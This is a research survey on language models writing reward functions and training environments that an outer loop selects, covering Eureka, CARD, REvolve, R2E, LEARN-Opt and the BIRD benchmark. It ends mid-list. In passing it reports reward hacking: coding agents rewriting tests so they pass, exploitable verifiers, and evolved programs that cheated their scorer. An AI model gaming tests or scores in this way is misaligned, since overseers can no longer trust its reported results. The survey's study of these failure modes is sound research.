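# Reward functions and training environments written by language models and selected by an outer loop

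## Rewards, training environments and the loop that selects them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a piece of code scores what it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote both the scoring code and the simulated world the model acts in by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write them. The language model drafts many versions, a surrounding program tests each one, and the versions with the best results go into training or serve as the starting point for further drafts. The model trained on them may be a robot controller, another language model or a later copy of the one that wrote them.

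The outer loop selects the reward functions and environments that score highest, so more searching gives better training material when the score is a good guide to the skill the designers want. With a poor score, the loop may select material that a model can cheat, has already mastered, or can master only by learning something else.

### A small example

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an agent in a six-by-six grid that walls divide into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. At each time step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it stops hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so a good agent has to go back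 and forth between the two corners.

The *environment* here is the grid with its rules and starting positions. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that maps what it observes (its square, its hunger, its thirst) to an action. The *reward function* is code that scores the policy's behaviour during training. In this world the score depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers specify the function, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The *inner loop* is the reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives reward and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. The environment and the reward function stay fixed during this loop.

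A *verifier* is the part of an environment that checks whether the policy has done a task. The grid hardly needs one, but in an environment for language models the task might be to repair a faulty program. The verifier is then often a set of tests that the repaired program must pass, and the reward can be as simple as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Somebody still has to choose the four numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. These practitioners wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, then changed the reward and trained again. An *outer loop* automates this routine. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of the four numbers, trained agents on each, and counted for how many of the 75,000 steps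 in their lifetime the agents were not hungry. Each reward function in such a search is a *candidate*, and the count is its *fitness*.

The winning reward function gave the agent 1.0 or 0.5 when it was not hungry, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. It penalises thirst even though the fitness measure does not count drinking. So did every candidate that beat the best reward function that ignored thirst. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When a reward function favoured not being thirsty too strongly, agents stayed near the water and ate too rarely.

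### The reward design problem

The general form of this search is the *reward design problem*. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, restate it for a system in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes reward code for simulated robots. Their statement has four parts:

- a world M, with its states, its actions and the rules by which actions change states
- a space of possible reward functions R
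- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function and returns the policy that it has trained on that reward in M
- a fitness function F, which takes a policy and returns one number.

The problem is to find the reward function R that maximizes F(A(R)). Eureka restricts the search to reward functions written as code and adds a sentence describing the task.

Eureka's restatement differs a little from the original. Singh and colleagues applied the fitness function F to an agent's whole learning history, averaged over a range of environments, so a reward scored higher if it made the agent learn quickly. Eureka applies F to the final policy. Both versions take F as given, and *REvolve* (2024), a later system of the same kind, treats this reliance on a given F as a weakness of Eureka.

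The usual obstacle to training directly on F, which already measures success, is that F is sparse. In the gridworld, an initially random policy gets no signal from a count of sated steps until it happens to eat while at the food and not thirsty. People care about high-quality outcomes, which are rare, but agents learn best from frequent feedback, so *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) uses the objective to select a reward, then trains the agent on that reward.

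Another obstacle is that, in Eureka's definition, the designer can only query F by submitting a policy and getting back a number. That number does not show which of the policy's many actions helped, and each new candidate needs a training run before there is a policy to submit. Where a query requires a trial on a physical robot or a person's judgement, querying F throughout training would also be too expensive. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) starts from the more general argument that when an agent is limited in its ability to reach its goals, its designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own, as with the thirst penalty.

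How much a designed reward helps, however, depends heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained four learning algorithms on a version of the gridworld with 200-step episodes, using reward functions written by experts. For two of the four, the best reward was the fitness itself, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Another reward produced an average of 232,055 sated steps over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm and 107 with another; the gap was smaller in thirty further runs but still significant. They also ranked 5,196 rewards under two settings of the discount factor, which determines how much the learner values later reward. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A reward selected by an outer loop may therefore do badly with a different learning algorithm or different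 settings.

### Reward, fitness and the intended skill

The reward, the fitness and the intended skill are easy to confuse. The reward trains the policy step by step. The outer loop uses the fitness to choose among rewards, and the policy never receives it. The intended skill is what the designers want the policy to learn, and no score measures it completely.

A reward can differ from the fitness without causing problems, as the thirst penalty shows, but it becomes a problem when it leads the agent away from the skill. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward for the gridworld, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. In at least one layout of food and water, the best policy under their reward was not the best at staying fed. One expert ranked the four states by how good each seemed, giving 1.0 for neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty.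 The ranking is sensible, but a learning algorithm adds up reward over time, so the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. An outer loop with the right fitness would discard this reward at once, because an agent that never eats scores zero.

Nothing inside the loop corrects the fitness in the same way. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths, and writes a reward without thinking of lava. The robot later meets lava and drives through it. That reward would have scored highly on a fitness measured only in worlds without lava.

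Faust and colleagues saw a milder case in practice. When they ranked rewards for a simulated humanoid by the benchmark's standard score, the humanoid learned to jump and fall in a loop. When they ranked rewards by the height the humanoid reached, it rose steadily to just above kneeling. It did not stand up in either case.

A reward function found by one search can also serve as the fitness measure in the next. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) ran two searches in a row for a robot that had to find its way through buildings. The first ranked reward functions by the robot's success at the true task, such as reaching its goal. The second ranked neural network designs by how much of the newly found reward they collected, so any flaw in that reward would have carried over into the choice of network.

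### When the candidates are tasks

For language models, the outer loop often searches over tasks, each with its own verifier, instead of reward functions for one fixed task. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and describes a cycle in which the environment generates tasks, an agent attempts them, and the environment evaluates the attempts and keeps the useful ones for training. In R-Zero, one of the systems covered, one model, the *task generator* (R-Zero's "challenger"), proposes tasks near the limit of what a second model, the *solver*, can do. The solver trains on a filtered set of these tasks, and the next round is harder. Another system, EnvGen, keeps generating environments that focus on skills the agent is weak at.

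A task's fitness depends on the solver's results. Typically the solver attempts the task several times, and the outer loop favours tasks that produce both successes and failures.

In the reward design problem, the same F ranks all the candidates and is separate from them. Here each candidate includes its own verifier. A faulty verifier gives the wrong reward during training and also distorts the results from which the outer loop computes the fitness, so the fitness may not reveal the fault. If the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers, a task that the solver cannot do at all will look well matched to its ability. Huang and colleagues note that most current methods of adapting tasks to the agent either use only tasks that a program can verify or need people to intervene to maintain quality.

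### Exploitable, trivial and detached candidates

Candidate reward functions and training environments can fail in three ways. Suppose the intended skill is finding and fixing bugs in programs, and a set of tests serves as the verifier.

A candidate is *exploitable* if the policy can get the reward without the skill. For example, if the policy can write to the folder that holds the tests, it can earn the reward either by repairing the fault or by rewriting the tests to accept anything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists test rewriting among the typical exploits of coding agents. The gridworld reward that kept an agent at the water was also exploitable, because the agent could earn it by eating but also without eating.

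A candidate is *trivial* if the policy already earns full reward on it before training. For example, the task might be to fix a misspelt variable name, which the policy does on every attempt. The verifier is sound and the policy completes the task correctly, but the candidate provides no training signal because every attempt gets the same reward.

A candidate is *detached* if a policy must learn something to earn the reward, but not the intended skill. For example, every generated "fault" might be a missing setting whose correct value is in the program's manual. The policy fails at first, improves with training, and passes tests that correctly check its fixes, without cheating. But it has learned to look things up in a manual and is no better at diagnosing faulty code.

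Protecting the test files would turn the exploitable task into a good one. The detached task has no comparable flaw to fix, so its author has to write a different task. Triviality depends on the policy as much as on the task, and a weaker model might still learn something from the task with the misspelt variable. A trivial task is also easier to detect than the other two, because the solver succeeds every time, whereas an exploitable or detached task can produce a rising reward curve that looks just like learning the skill.

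### Reward search before language models

Singh and colleagues enumerated candidate rewards to study where rewards come from, not to offer a practical method. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced enumeration with genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs and breeds new ones from the fittest. On the same gridworld, the evolved rewards beat the best enumerated one, and irrelevant input variables slowed the search only slightly. A longer paper from that year, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), suggested that such a search might be most useful for agents that face a range of environments, agents whose environment changes over time, and agents with little time to learn.

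Chiang et al. and Faust et al. applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, with a narrower space of candidates. People wrote the reward terms, such as distance to the goal or a penalty for collisions, and the search tuned parameters such as the terms' weights. Faust et al. trained up to 1,000 agents per search. On their hardest task, making a humanoid travel as far as possible, tuning the reward gave a 489% improvement over tuning the learning algorithm's settings.

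Language models again widened the range of reward functions that could be searched. Language to Rewards (2023) used one model to fill in a template describing the robot's motion and a second to turn that description into calls to reward functions that people had already written. Eureka dropped the templates and had GPT-4 read the environment's code and write the whole reward as a Python program. In one example from Ma and colleagues, for a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 changed a constant inside one term. It also rewrote the formula of another term and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, two changes that a search over weights cannot make.

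## Searching over reward code with a language model

A language model can write a complete reward function in one attempt, but many of its attempts crash or train poor policies. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in October 2023, therefore writes rewards in batches, trains a policy on each one and revises the best. Many later systems extend this loop or use it as a baseline.

### One run of Eureka

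The prompt to GPT-4 contains a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the simulator source code that computes the policy's observations. This code exposes the variables a reward may use, such as the height of the torso or the position of a fingertip. The prompt also gives general advice on writing rewards, but no examples and no task-specific hints. Each reward program has to return the total reward and the separate value of each component.

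One iteration has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, each independently of the others.
2. The system trains a policy on every program that runs, always with the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the same settings.
3. The fitness function F scores each policy, and the reward behind the best policy wins the batch.
4. A script summarises the winner's training in text, listing the fitness and the value of each reward component at regular points.
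5. GPT-4 receives the winning program with this summary and writes 16 new programs that try to improve on it.

Writing 16 programs at a time makes it likely that at least one will work. If half of all programs crashed, only about one batch in 65,000 would contain no working program. In these experiments, the first batch always contained at least one working program.

A run lasts five iterations, so it trains up to 80 policies. Ma and colleagues made five independent runs for each environment, for a total of up to 400 policies, and then trained five more on the final reward. This is practical only because the simulator, IsaacGym, runs on graphics processors and speeds up learning by up to a thousand times. One run took less than a day on eight A100 processors.

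The prompt for each new batch of reward functions includes only the best one from the previous batch, so the search builds on that one even if the entire batch was worse than the batch before it. The system separately stores the best reward function of the whole run and returns it at the end.

### What a revision changes

The text summary helps GPT-4 identify which part of the reward to change, which it cannot do from the fitness alone. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that stays nearly constant throughout training, because the learner cannot optimise it as written. It should also scale down any component that is much larger than the others. In one humanoid running example, the velocity component rose from about 1 to 204 during training while the posture component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for energy use, and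 the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The table below gives the edits to the hand-rotation reward as formulas. Here d is how far the object's orientation is from its target, m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and w is how fast the object spins. The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as x grows.

| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20·d) | exp(−30·d) |
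| Distance | m | exp(−10·m), kept between 0 and 1 |
| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5·(w − 0.5)) if w is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5·rotation + 0.3·distance − 0.2·penalty |

The revision corrects the sign of the old distance term, which gave more reward the further the fingers were from the object. However, the new penalty is also flawed, because it shrinks as the object spins faster. It subtracts 0.2 just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5.

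A fuller example from the same task contains a penalty of the same shape, with a threshold of 5. GPT-4's note describes the penalty as one for large angular velocities, but the formula computes something else. The program still scored 10.43, against 9.29 for the version without the penalty. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance. The outer loop selects programs by their results, and no step checks that a component matches its name or comment. Code is easier to inspect than a neural network that outputs a reward, but anyone inspecting it has to read the formulas, not just the names and comments.

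### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 2023, with an early version of GPT-4, on nine IsaacGym tasks and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. They mainly compared its reward functions with the ones that came with each benchmark, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, which matches 24 out of 29. They also say that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 others, which also adds up to 24, so the 83% may include some ties.

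The mean improvement was 52%. The underlying measure for the IsaacGym tasks is the human-normalised score:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the fitness of the policies trained on one kind of reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on F. A score of 0 means the new reward does no better than training on F, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the human reward. A few tasks had extreme values, such as 11.98 for one reward for opening a cabinet drawer, so Ma and colleagues limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks.

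Most of the rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. The drawer reward, which had a correlation of −0.30, adds two terms for bringing the gripper to the handle, each at most 1, to a term that grows exponentially as the drawer opens. This last term reaches about 2,400 when the drawer is open far enough to count as success. The low correlations are evidence that GPT-4 was not simply reproducing rewards from its training data. They also mean that a reviewer cannot judge such a reward by how closely it resembles an expert's.

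Expert rewards were still useful as a starting point. When Ma and colleagues replaced the first batch with a human reward, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. On a kettle task, one revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

Some skills needed staged training as well as a good reward. To teach a simulated hand to spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations. This policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, while a policy trained on the sequence from scratch did not complete a single cycle.

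Two further experiments tested weaker versions of the system. The first removed the component values from the text summary, so GPT-4 saw only the fitness during training. The average normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell more on tasks with many variables. This experiment averaged over the independent runs, whereas the other results use the best run. The second experiment replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Performance fell, but the rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most IsaacGym tasks.

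### The same score for selection and results

All of these results are measured in F, the same score used to select the rewards. For each task, the comparison is between one human reward and the best of up to 400 candidates by that score, so selection alone should give Eureka some advantage.

There are two good replies to this objection. First, the human rewards were scored on the same measure, and they had the advantage that the benchmarks' PPO settings were tuned to make them work well. Second, each candidate gets only one training run during the search, so a winner's score may be partly due to luck. Ma and colleagues therefore trained five new policies on every final reward and reported the average.

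Fresh training runs remove the effect of luck but not the errors in F. The kettle task, for example, is described as using the hands to pour water from the kettle into a bucket, but F counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. A policy could reach a success rate of 0.91 without pouring anything, and five new training runs would reproduce that rate.

A stricter test measures the result on something the search did not use. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this for a related problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network estimates how much more often an expert visits a situation than the policy does, and a short formula turns this estimate into a reward. They had a language model evolve the formula in one simple video game, Space Invaders, with the distance between the policy's behaviour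 and the expert's as the fitness. They then tested the winning formula in other games and on simulated robots, and measured how much of the task's own reward the policies earned. The formula outperformed the human-designed alternatives there too, and it also worked with learning algorithms that the search had not used. Eureka's rewards are each written for a single task, so they cannot be tested this broadly, but they could be tested with a second measure of success on the same task.

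### Does the search need iteration?

Ma and colleagues call their evolutionary search "indispensable" to Eureka's final performance. Their main evidence is a comparison between two iterations of Eureka, which produce 32 rewards, and 32 rewards that GPT-4 wrote from the initial prompt without revision. Eureka performed better on both benchmarks. However, the full search produces 80 rewards per run, and the paper does not compare it with 80 independent ones.

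Later work on similar searches gives more reason for doubt. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied systems in which a language model repeatedly edits a program to raise its score. They compared 600 logged runs, covering three search methods on five tasks, with 8,000 programs per task that a model had written from the task description, each independently of the others. The tasks, such as scheduling transactions or packing circles into a square, came from computer systems and mathematics.

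Their main argument is that evolution uses more tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt than independent sampling. An evolutionary step used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens because its prompt contains the current program and part of the archive of earlier ones. An independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000, so independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens. With tokens held equal, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

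These figures exclude programs that cheated the scorer. Before Oved and colleagues checked for cheating, one evolutionary method appeared to be five times as good as sampling at scheduling transactions, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. With such programs removed, the advantage fell to 2%.

The finding does not transfer directly to reward search. In the tasks it came from, the scorer can evaluate a program directly, so tokens make up much of the cost. Eureka must also train a policy for every candidate, so six times as many attempts would require six times as many training runs. Comparing equal numbers of candidates, as Ma and colleagues did, is therefore fairer for rewards than for programs that can be scored directly. Eureka's prompts also do not grow in the same way, since they contain only the latest winner.

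Even with equal numbers of candidates, though, the advantage in the 12 close cases was 6% or less. The budgets in those cases were thousands of programs, and by that point further sampling brought little improvement. Oved and colleagues say their comparison favours sampling because the evolutionary runs were still improving when it ended. Eureka used only a few dozen candidates, and a good revision may matter more with so few.

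Revision helped on Eureka's robot tasks with a small budget, and it helped more when GPT-4 could see how each reward component had behaved. This evidence doesn't establish that revision is "indispensable", because it is unknown whether revision would still be ahead after 80 or 400 independent attempts. The Heilbronn results suggest that this depends on the task, particularly on whether small changes to a good program keep improving it.

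### Testing candidates before training

Training uses most of the loop's compute, and several methods try to do less of it. *Text2Reward* (2023), which appeared a month before Eureka, did without a large search. A language model wrote a reward program from a compact description of the environment, and people could then suggest corrections. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards matched or beat those trained on expert rewards in success rate and speed of learning. However, a program written in a single attempt often fails to run, and corrections take people's time.

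Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, kept the automatic revision but added a test that needs no training. Their system, CARD, trains a policy on the first reward and stores some of its attempts at the task, both successful and failed. When the language model revises the reward, CARD first applies the new version to the stored attempts. The ideal condition is that every successful attempt earns more than every failed one:

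lowest average reward of a success > highest average reward of a failure

The averages are per time step because successful attempts often end early, and with totals a long failure could collect more reward than a short success. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if it puts enough of the attempts in the right order, with a threshold of 0.8. CARD returns a rejected reward to the language model with an explanation, without any training.

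CARD queries the language model three times, once for an initial attempt and twice for revisions, while Eureka made 96 queries in the same comparison. CARD used about 14,000 tokens on average, and Eureka used 663,000. Sun and colleagues found that CARD matched or beat the baselines on 12 manipulation tasks. A third revision helped on two difficult tasks but considerably reduced performance on two others, possibly because the language model made unwanted changes to a reward that was already good.

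The ordering test takes little compute, but it only covers behaviour that is already in the store. A reward may rank the old attempts correctly and still give a high score to an exploit that no earlier policy has tried. A reward can also pass the test easily if it includes a large bonus for completing the task. On a task where a robot unlocks a door, the language model added such a bonus and made other changes after feedback from the test, and the success rate rose significantly. On a task where success is rare, a policy might never reach the bonus and so learn nothing from it.

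*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for a reward function for a robot that moves through a crowd. It tests candidates in three stages, each of which takes more compute than the last. In the first stage, the system ranks a set of recorded trajectories by each candidate reward, then scores the reward by how well this ranking correlates with one from simple rules that put success first, then progress, then collisions. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so the system can evolve many candidates. In the second stage, it trains small policies briefly, and the language model adjusts each reward in response to the results. It runs full training only in the third stage, for a few rounds.

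With people moving unpredictably, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, against 91.4% with CARD, 86.7% with Eureka and 89.4% with CrowdNav++, an existing navigation method with a hand-written reward. Eureka's reward did worse than the hand-written one here, unlike on most of Eureka's own benchmarks. All three searched rewards did worse than CrowdNav++ on the intrusion-time ratio, which measures how much of the time the robot gets in people's way. The ratio was 4.2 for CrowdNav++ and between 7.2 and 7.7 for the searched rewards. The first-stage rules do not include intrusion, and the searches seem to have raised the success rate partly by letting the robot intrude more.

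### Remembering more than the last winner

Other methods still run the training but try to get more out of each result. *REvolve* describes Eureka as a greedy search rather than an evolutionary one, because Eureka changes only the best candidate and discards the rest, including weak rewards that may contain a useful component. *REvolve* instead spreads its rewards over 13 separate populations. GPT-4 either changes one component of a reward or combines the best components of two, and a new reward enters its population if its fitness is at least the population's average. Rewards occasionally move between populations. This keeps the candidates varied and makes the search less likely to settle early on one design.

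The other change is that *REvolve* derives fitness from human preferences instead of a given F. Its reason is that anyone who can write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward as well. This argument is too strong for tasks with a clear but sparse F, such as opening a drawer, but more convincing for driving, where good behaviour is hard to define. In each generation, ten people watched pairs of short videos of the trained policies and chose the better one in each pair. The Elo system, which rates chess players from their game results, turned these choices into fitness scores. The viewers also marked what they liked and what needed work, and GPT-4 received these comments with the reward.

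In the final comparison, a new group of viewers gave the driving policy from *REvolve* a rating of 1575, compared with 1499 for Eureka with the same kind of human feedback and 1586 for a human driver. Without human feedback, REvolve scored 1529 and Eureka 1411, so the populations seem to help even without it. Each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 processors, and the results come from only two random seeds.

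*REvolve* also tests the best rewards by using them to train new policies in two driving environments that the search had not used. In the harder one, which had heavier traffic, the policy trained with the *REvolve* reward reached a fitness of 0.68, compared with 0.57 for Eureka's reward and 0.48 for an expert's. But that policy lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed them all.

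Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that greedy search settles too early and that population search can spend too much effort on exploration. Both also lose the sequence of changes that led from a weak reward to a strong one. Their system stores this history as a tree, in which each node is a reward with its training results and each branch is a series of revisions. To choose where to continue, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. Starting at the root, it moves repeatedly to the child node with the highest value of

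(Q − Qmin) / (Qmax − Qmin) + λ · (√(2 · log(Nparent + 1) / Nchild) + v)

Q reflects the fitness of a reward and its descendants. N is the number of visits, so the square root favours nodes that the search has rarely tried. The weight λ falls during the search, which shifts the emphasis from exploring to using what works. The last term, v, is the language model's own estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert policy. Gao and colleagues added it because early rewards on hard tasks often score close to zero, so their fitness gives little basis for choosing which to pursue. The early search therefore depends partly on a language model's judgment of model-written code.

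At the chosen node, the language model edits the reward in one of five ways. It can change the reward's structure, adjust its weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason from the history of the branch, or try something unlike the existing designs. The method aims to produce better candidates, but it doesn't reduce the training each one needs.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates rewards in batches of 16, as Eureka does, but corrects Eureka's short memory by keeping a pool of the five best rewards found so far. (It is unrelated to R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for coding agents.) Three prompts draw on the pool. The "Explorer" prompt is for designs that differ from the existing ones, the "Guardian" prompt for careful changes that make the best reward more stable, and the "Evolver" prompt for combinations of two rewards. The early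 batches come mostly from the Explorer prompt, and the later ones mostly from the other two.

Chang and colleagues compared four of these systems on six IsaacGym tasks, all with the language model Qwen3-Max. The table shows human-normalised averages calculated from their scores for the individual tasks. (For REvolve they print an average of 1.85, which does not match its task scores.)

| Reward from | All six tasks | Without the drawer task |
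|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The order is the same in both columns, but most of the difference comes from one task, opening a cabinet drawer. The human reward scored only 0.12 on that task and R2E scored a perfect 1.00, so R2E's normalised score was above 8. On the other five tasks the systems were much closer, and the variation between training runs was sometimes larger than the gap between two methods. On the task of turning an object with a robot hand, for instance, R2E scored 8.96 and RF-Agent 7.97, but RF-Agent's standard deviation was 3.58. Eureka scored 4.93 on this task, below the human reward's 6.94, although in Ma and colleagues' own experiments with GPT-4 it matched or beat the human rewards on every IsaacGym task.

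## Choosing the score that ranks the candidates

Most of the systems described so far rank candidates by the score their benchmark provides. Outside a benchmark, someone has to choose that score, and the choice determines which reward functions the search keeps.

A run in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how much depends on the choice of score. Researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic ran Eureka on a task in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the code checks, which test whether a program parses, avoids forbidden commands and returns finite numbers when it runs for one step. After a million steps of training on each reward, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never pressed it. Since every reward had passed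 the checks, the selection depended entirely on the fitness score. If that score had measured only how close the hand came to the button, Eureka might have kept a reward that trained the arm to hover near the button without pressing it.

### Where the fitness can come from

The most direct option is a success measure that a person writes for the task. On Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks, this is a yes-or-no test of whether the policy did the task. Such a measure is fast, gives the same result every time and is easy to inspect. However, it covers only what its author thought of, and small details of its definition affect the score. For example, the usual score on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks that includes the button, counts an episode as a success if the success flag switches on at any time step. A policy that pushes an object onto its target and then off again would pass.

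Writing the measure can also require access to the simulator's internals. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the fitness for two running tasks in a newer release of Eureka relied on an internal variable that was missing from the policy's observation code. They rewrote the fitness in terms of forward speed, but had to use other simulator internals to do so.

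A second option is the shipped reward, the expert-written function that comes with the environment. A search can rank policies by how much of it they collect. This takes no extra work, and the score rises gradually with progress, so it can rank two policies that both fail, whereas a yes-or-no test would give both zero. However, the environment's developers chose the reward's terms to help a policy learn. For instance, a term that rewards moving towards a target also rewards a policy that never reaches it.

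Human preferences can capture qualities that nobody has managed to put into a formula, which is why *REvolve* used them for driving. But people have to watch new videos for every generation of candidates, and they can only judge what a video shows.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can replace the viewers. In *RDA* (2026), the user gives an instruction such as "with natural motion, walk to the package and push it with both hands". The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes each reward as a weighted sum with one component per subtask. After training, it rates frames from the policy's attempts against each subtask, and the loop keeps the reward with the best average rating. The rating can therefore reflect how the policy does the task, whereas a plain success rate would ignore "with natural motion" and "both hands".

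However, the model sees only part of the behaviour. When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this method, the model received 20 evenly spaced frames from each attempt. In a 1,000-step attempt, that is one frame every 50 steps, so a brief collision could easily fall between two frames.

### Metrics that the language model derives itself

Cardenoso and Caarls went further and had the language model write the fitness as well as the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the robot and the task in ordinary language, without simulator code or a success measure. It works as follows:

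1. The language model writes eight reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and records the policy's observations and actions in a table.
2. A planning prompt asks the model what good behaviour would look like and how to measure it.
3. A coding prompt turns the answer into two programs, one that computes the metric from the table and one that ranks the candidates by it. Together they form an "analyzer".
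4. The system builds three analyzers in this way. Each picks its preferred candidate, and the majority decides.
5. The model revises the winner over five rounds, with the same three analyzers choosing each time.

Using several analyzers reduces the risk that one badly chosen metric will misdirect the whole search. It protects less against a misreading that all of them share. The same description also guides the writing of the rewards, so a reward and the metric used to select it could contain the same mistake.

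Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt on five tasks with gpt-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI. They ran each search ten times, trained new policies on the resulting rewards with four new random seeds, and scored these policies with metrics they had written themselves. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that used these metrics during the search. The table shows the average over ten runs.

| Task and measure | Shipped reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, own metrics | LEARN-Opt, human metrics |
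|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant": speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Drawer: share of steps with the drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter: distance from the target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Pole balancing: squared angle error, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |

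The average run of every search method did worse than the shipped reward on all five tasks. The human metrics made a large difference for the ant and the quadcopter. They also made the ant runs more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 2.50 to 0.41. They made little difference for the humanoid and the drawer, and the pole-balancing average got worse. The comparison somewhat favours the human metrics because they also supplied the final scores.

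The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the shipped reward on four of the five tasks, although some of these gains were within the noise. Cardenoso and Caarls therefore recommend running the search several times and keeping the best result. But they identified the best run with their own metrics, which LEARN-Opt is meant to make unnecessary. A user without such metrics would have to choose between runs using the analyzers, and they report no results for that case.

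LEARN-Opt can find good rewards without a human-written fitness function, but the evidence for this comes from human-written metrics, which also helped to set up the system. To decide how many analyzers to use, Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of candidates and checked how often the analyzers' vote agreed with the human-written metrics. Agreement rose up to three analyzers and then levelled off. It fell when each analyzer used more metrics.

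### Fourteen methods in one framework

Papers use different simulators, language models and training budgets, so it is hard to tell whether a method's advantage comes from its fitness score, its search or something incidental. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which puts 14 published methods into one framework. Each method is a list of settings for the same loop that specify how to write, check, train on, score and select candidates. Methods with the same setting use the same code for it.

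The main comparison covers six methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R\*, an extension of Eureka that swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and, for RDA, also judged the videos. Each search trained 40 policies in five batches of eight, except that CARD trained only four. The 21 tasks come from four collections:

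- Meta-World, with ten robot-arm tasks
- MuJoCo, with five tasks for simple simulated bodies
- Assistax, with four tasks in which a robot arm helps a person, for example by feeding them
- HumanoidBench, with a humanoid that has to walk or crawl.

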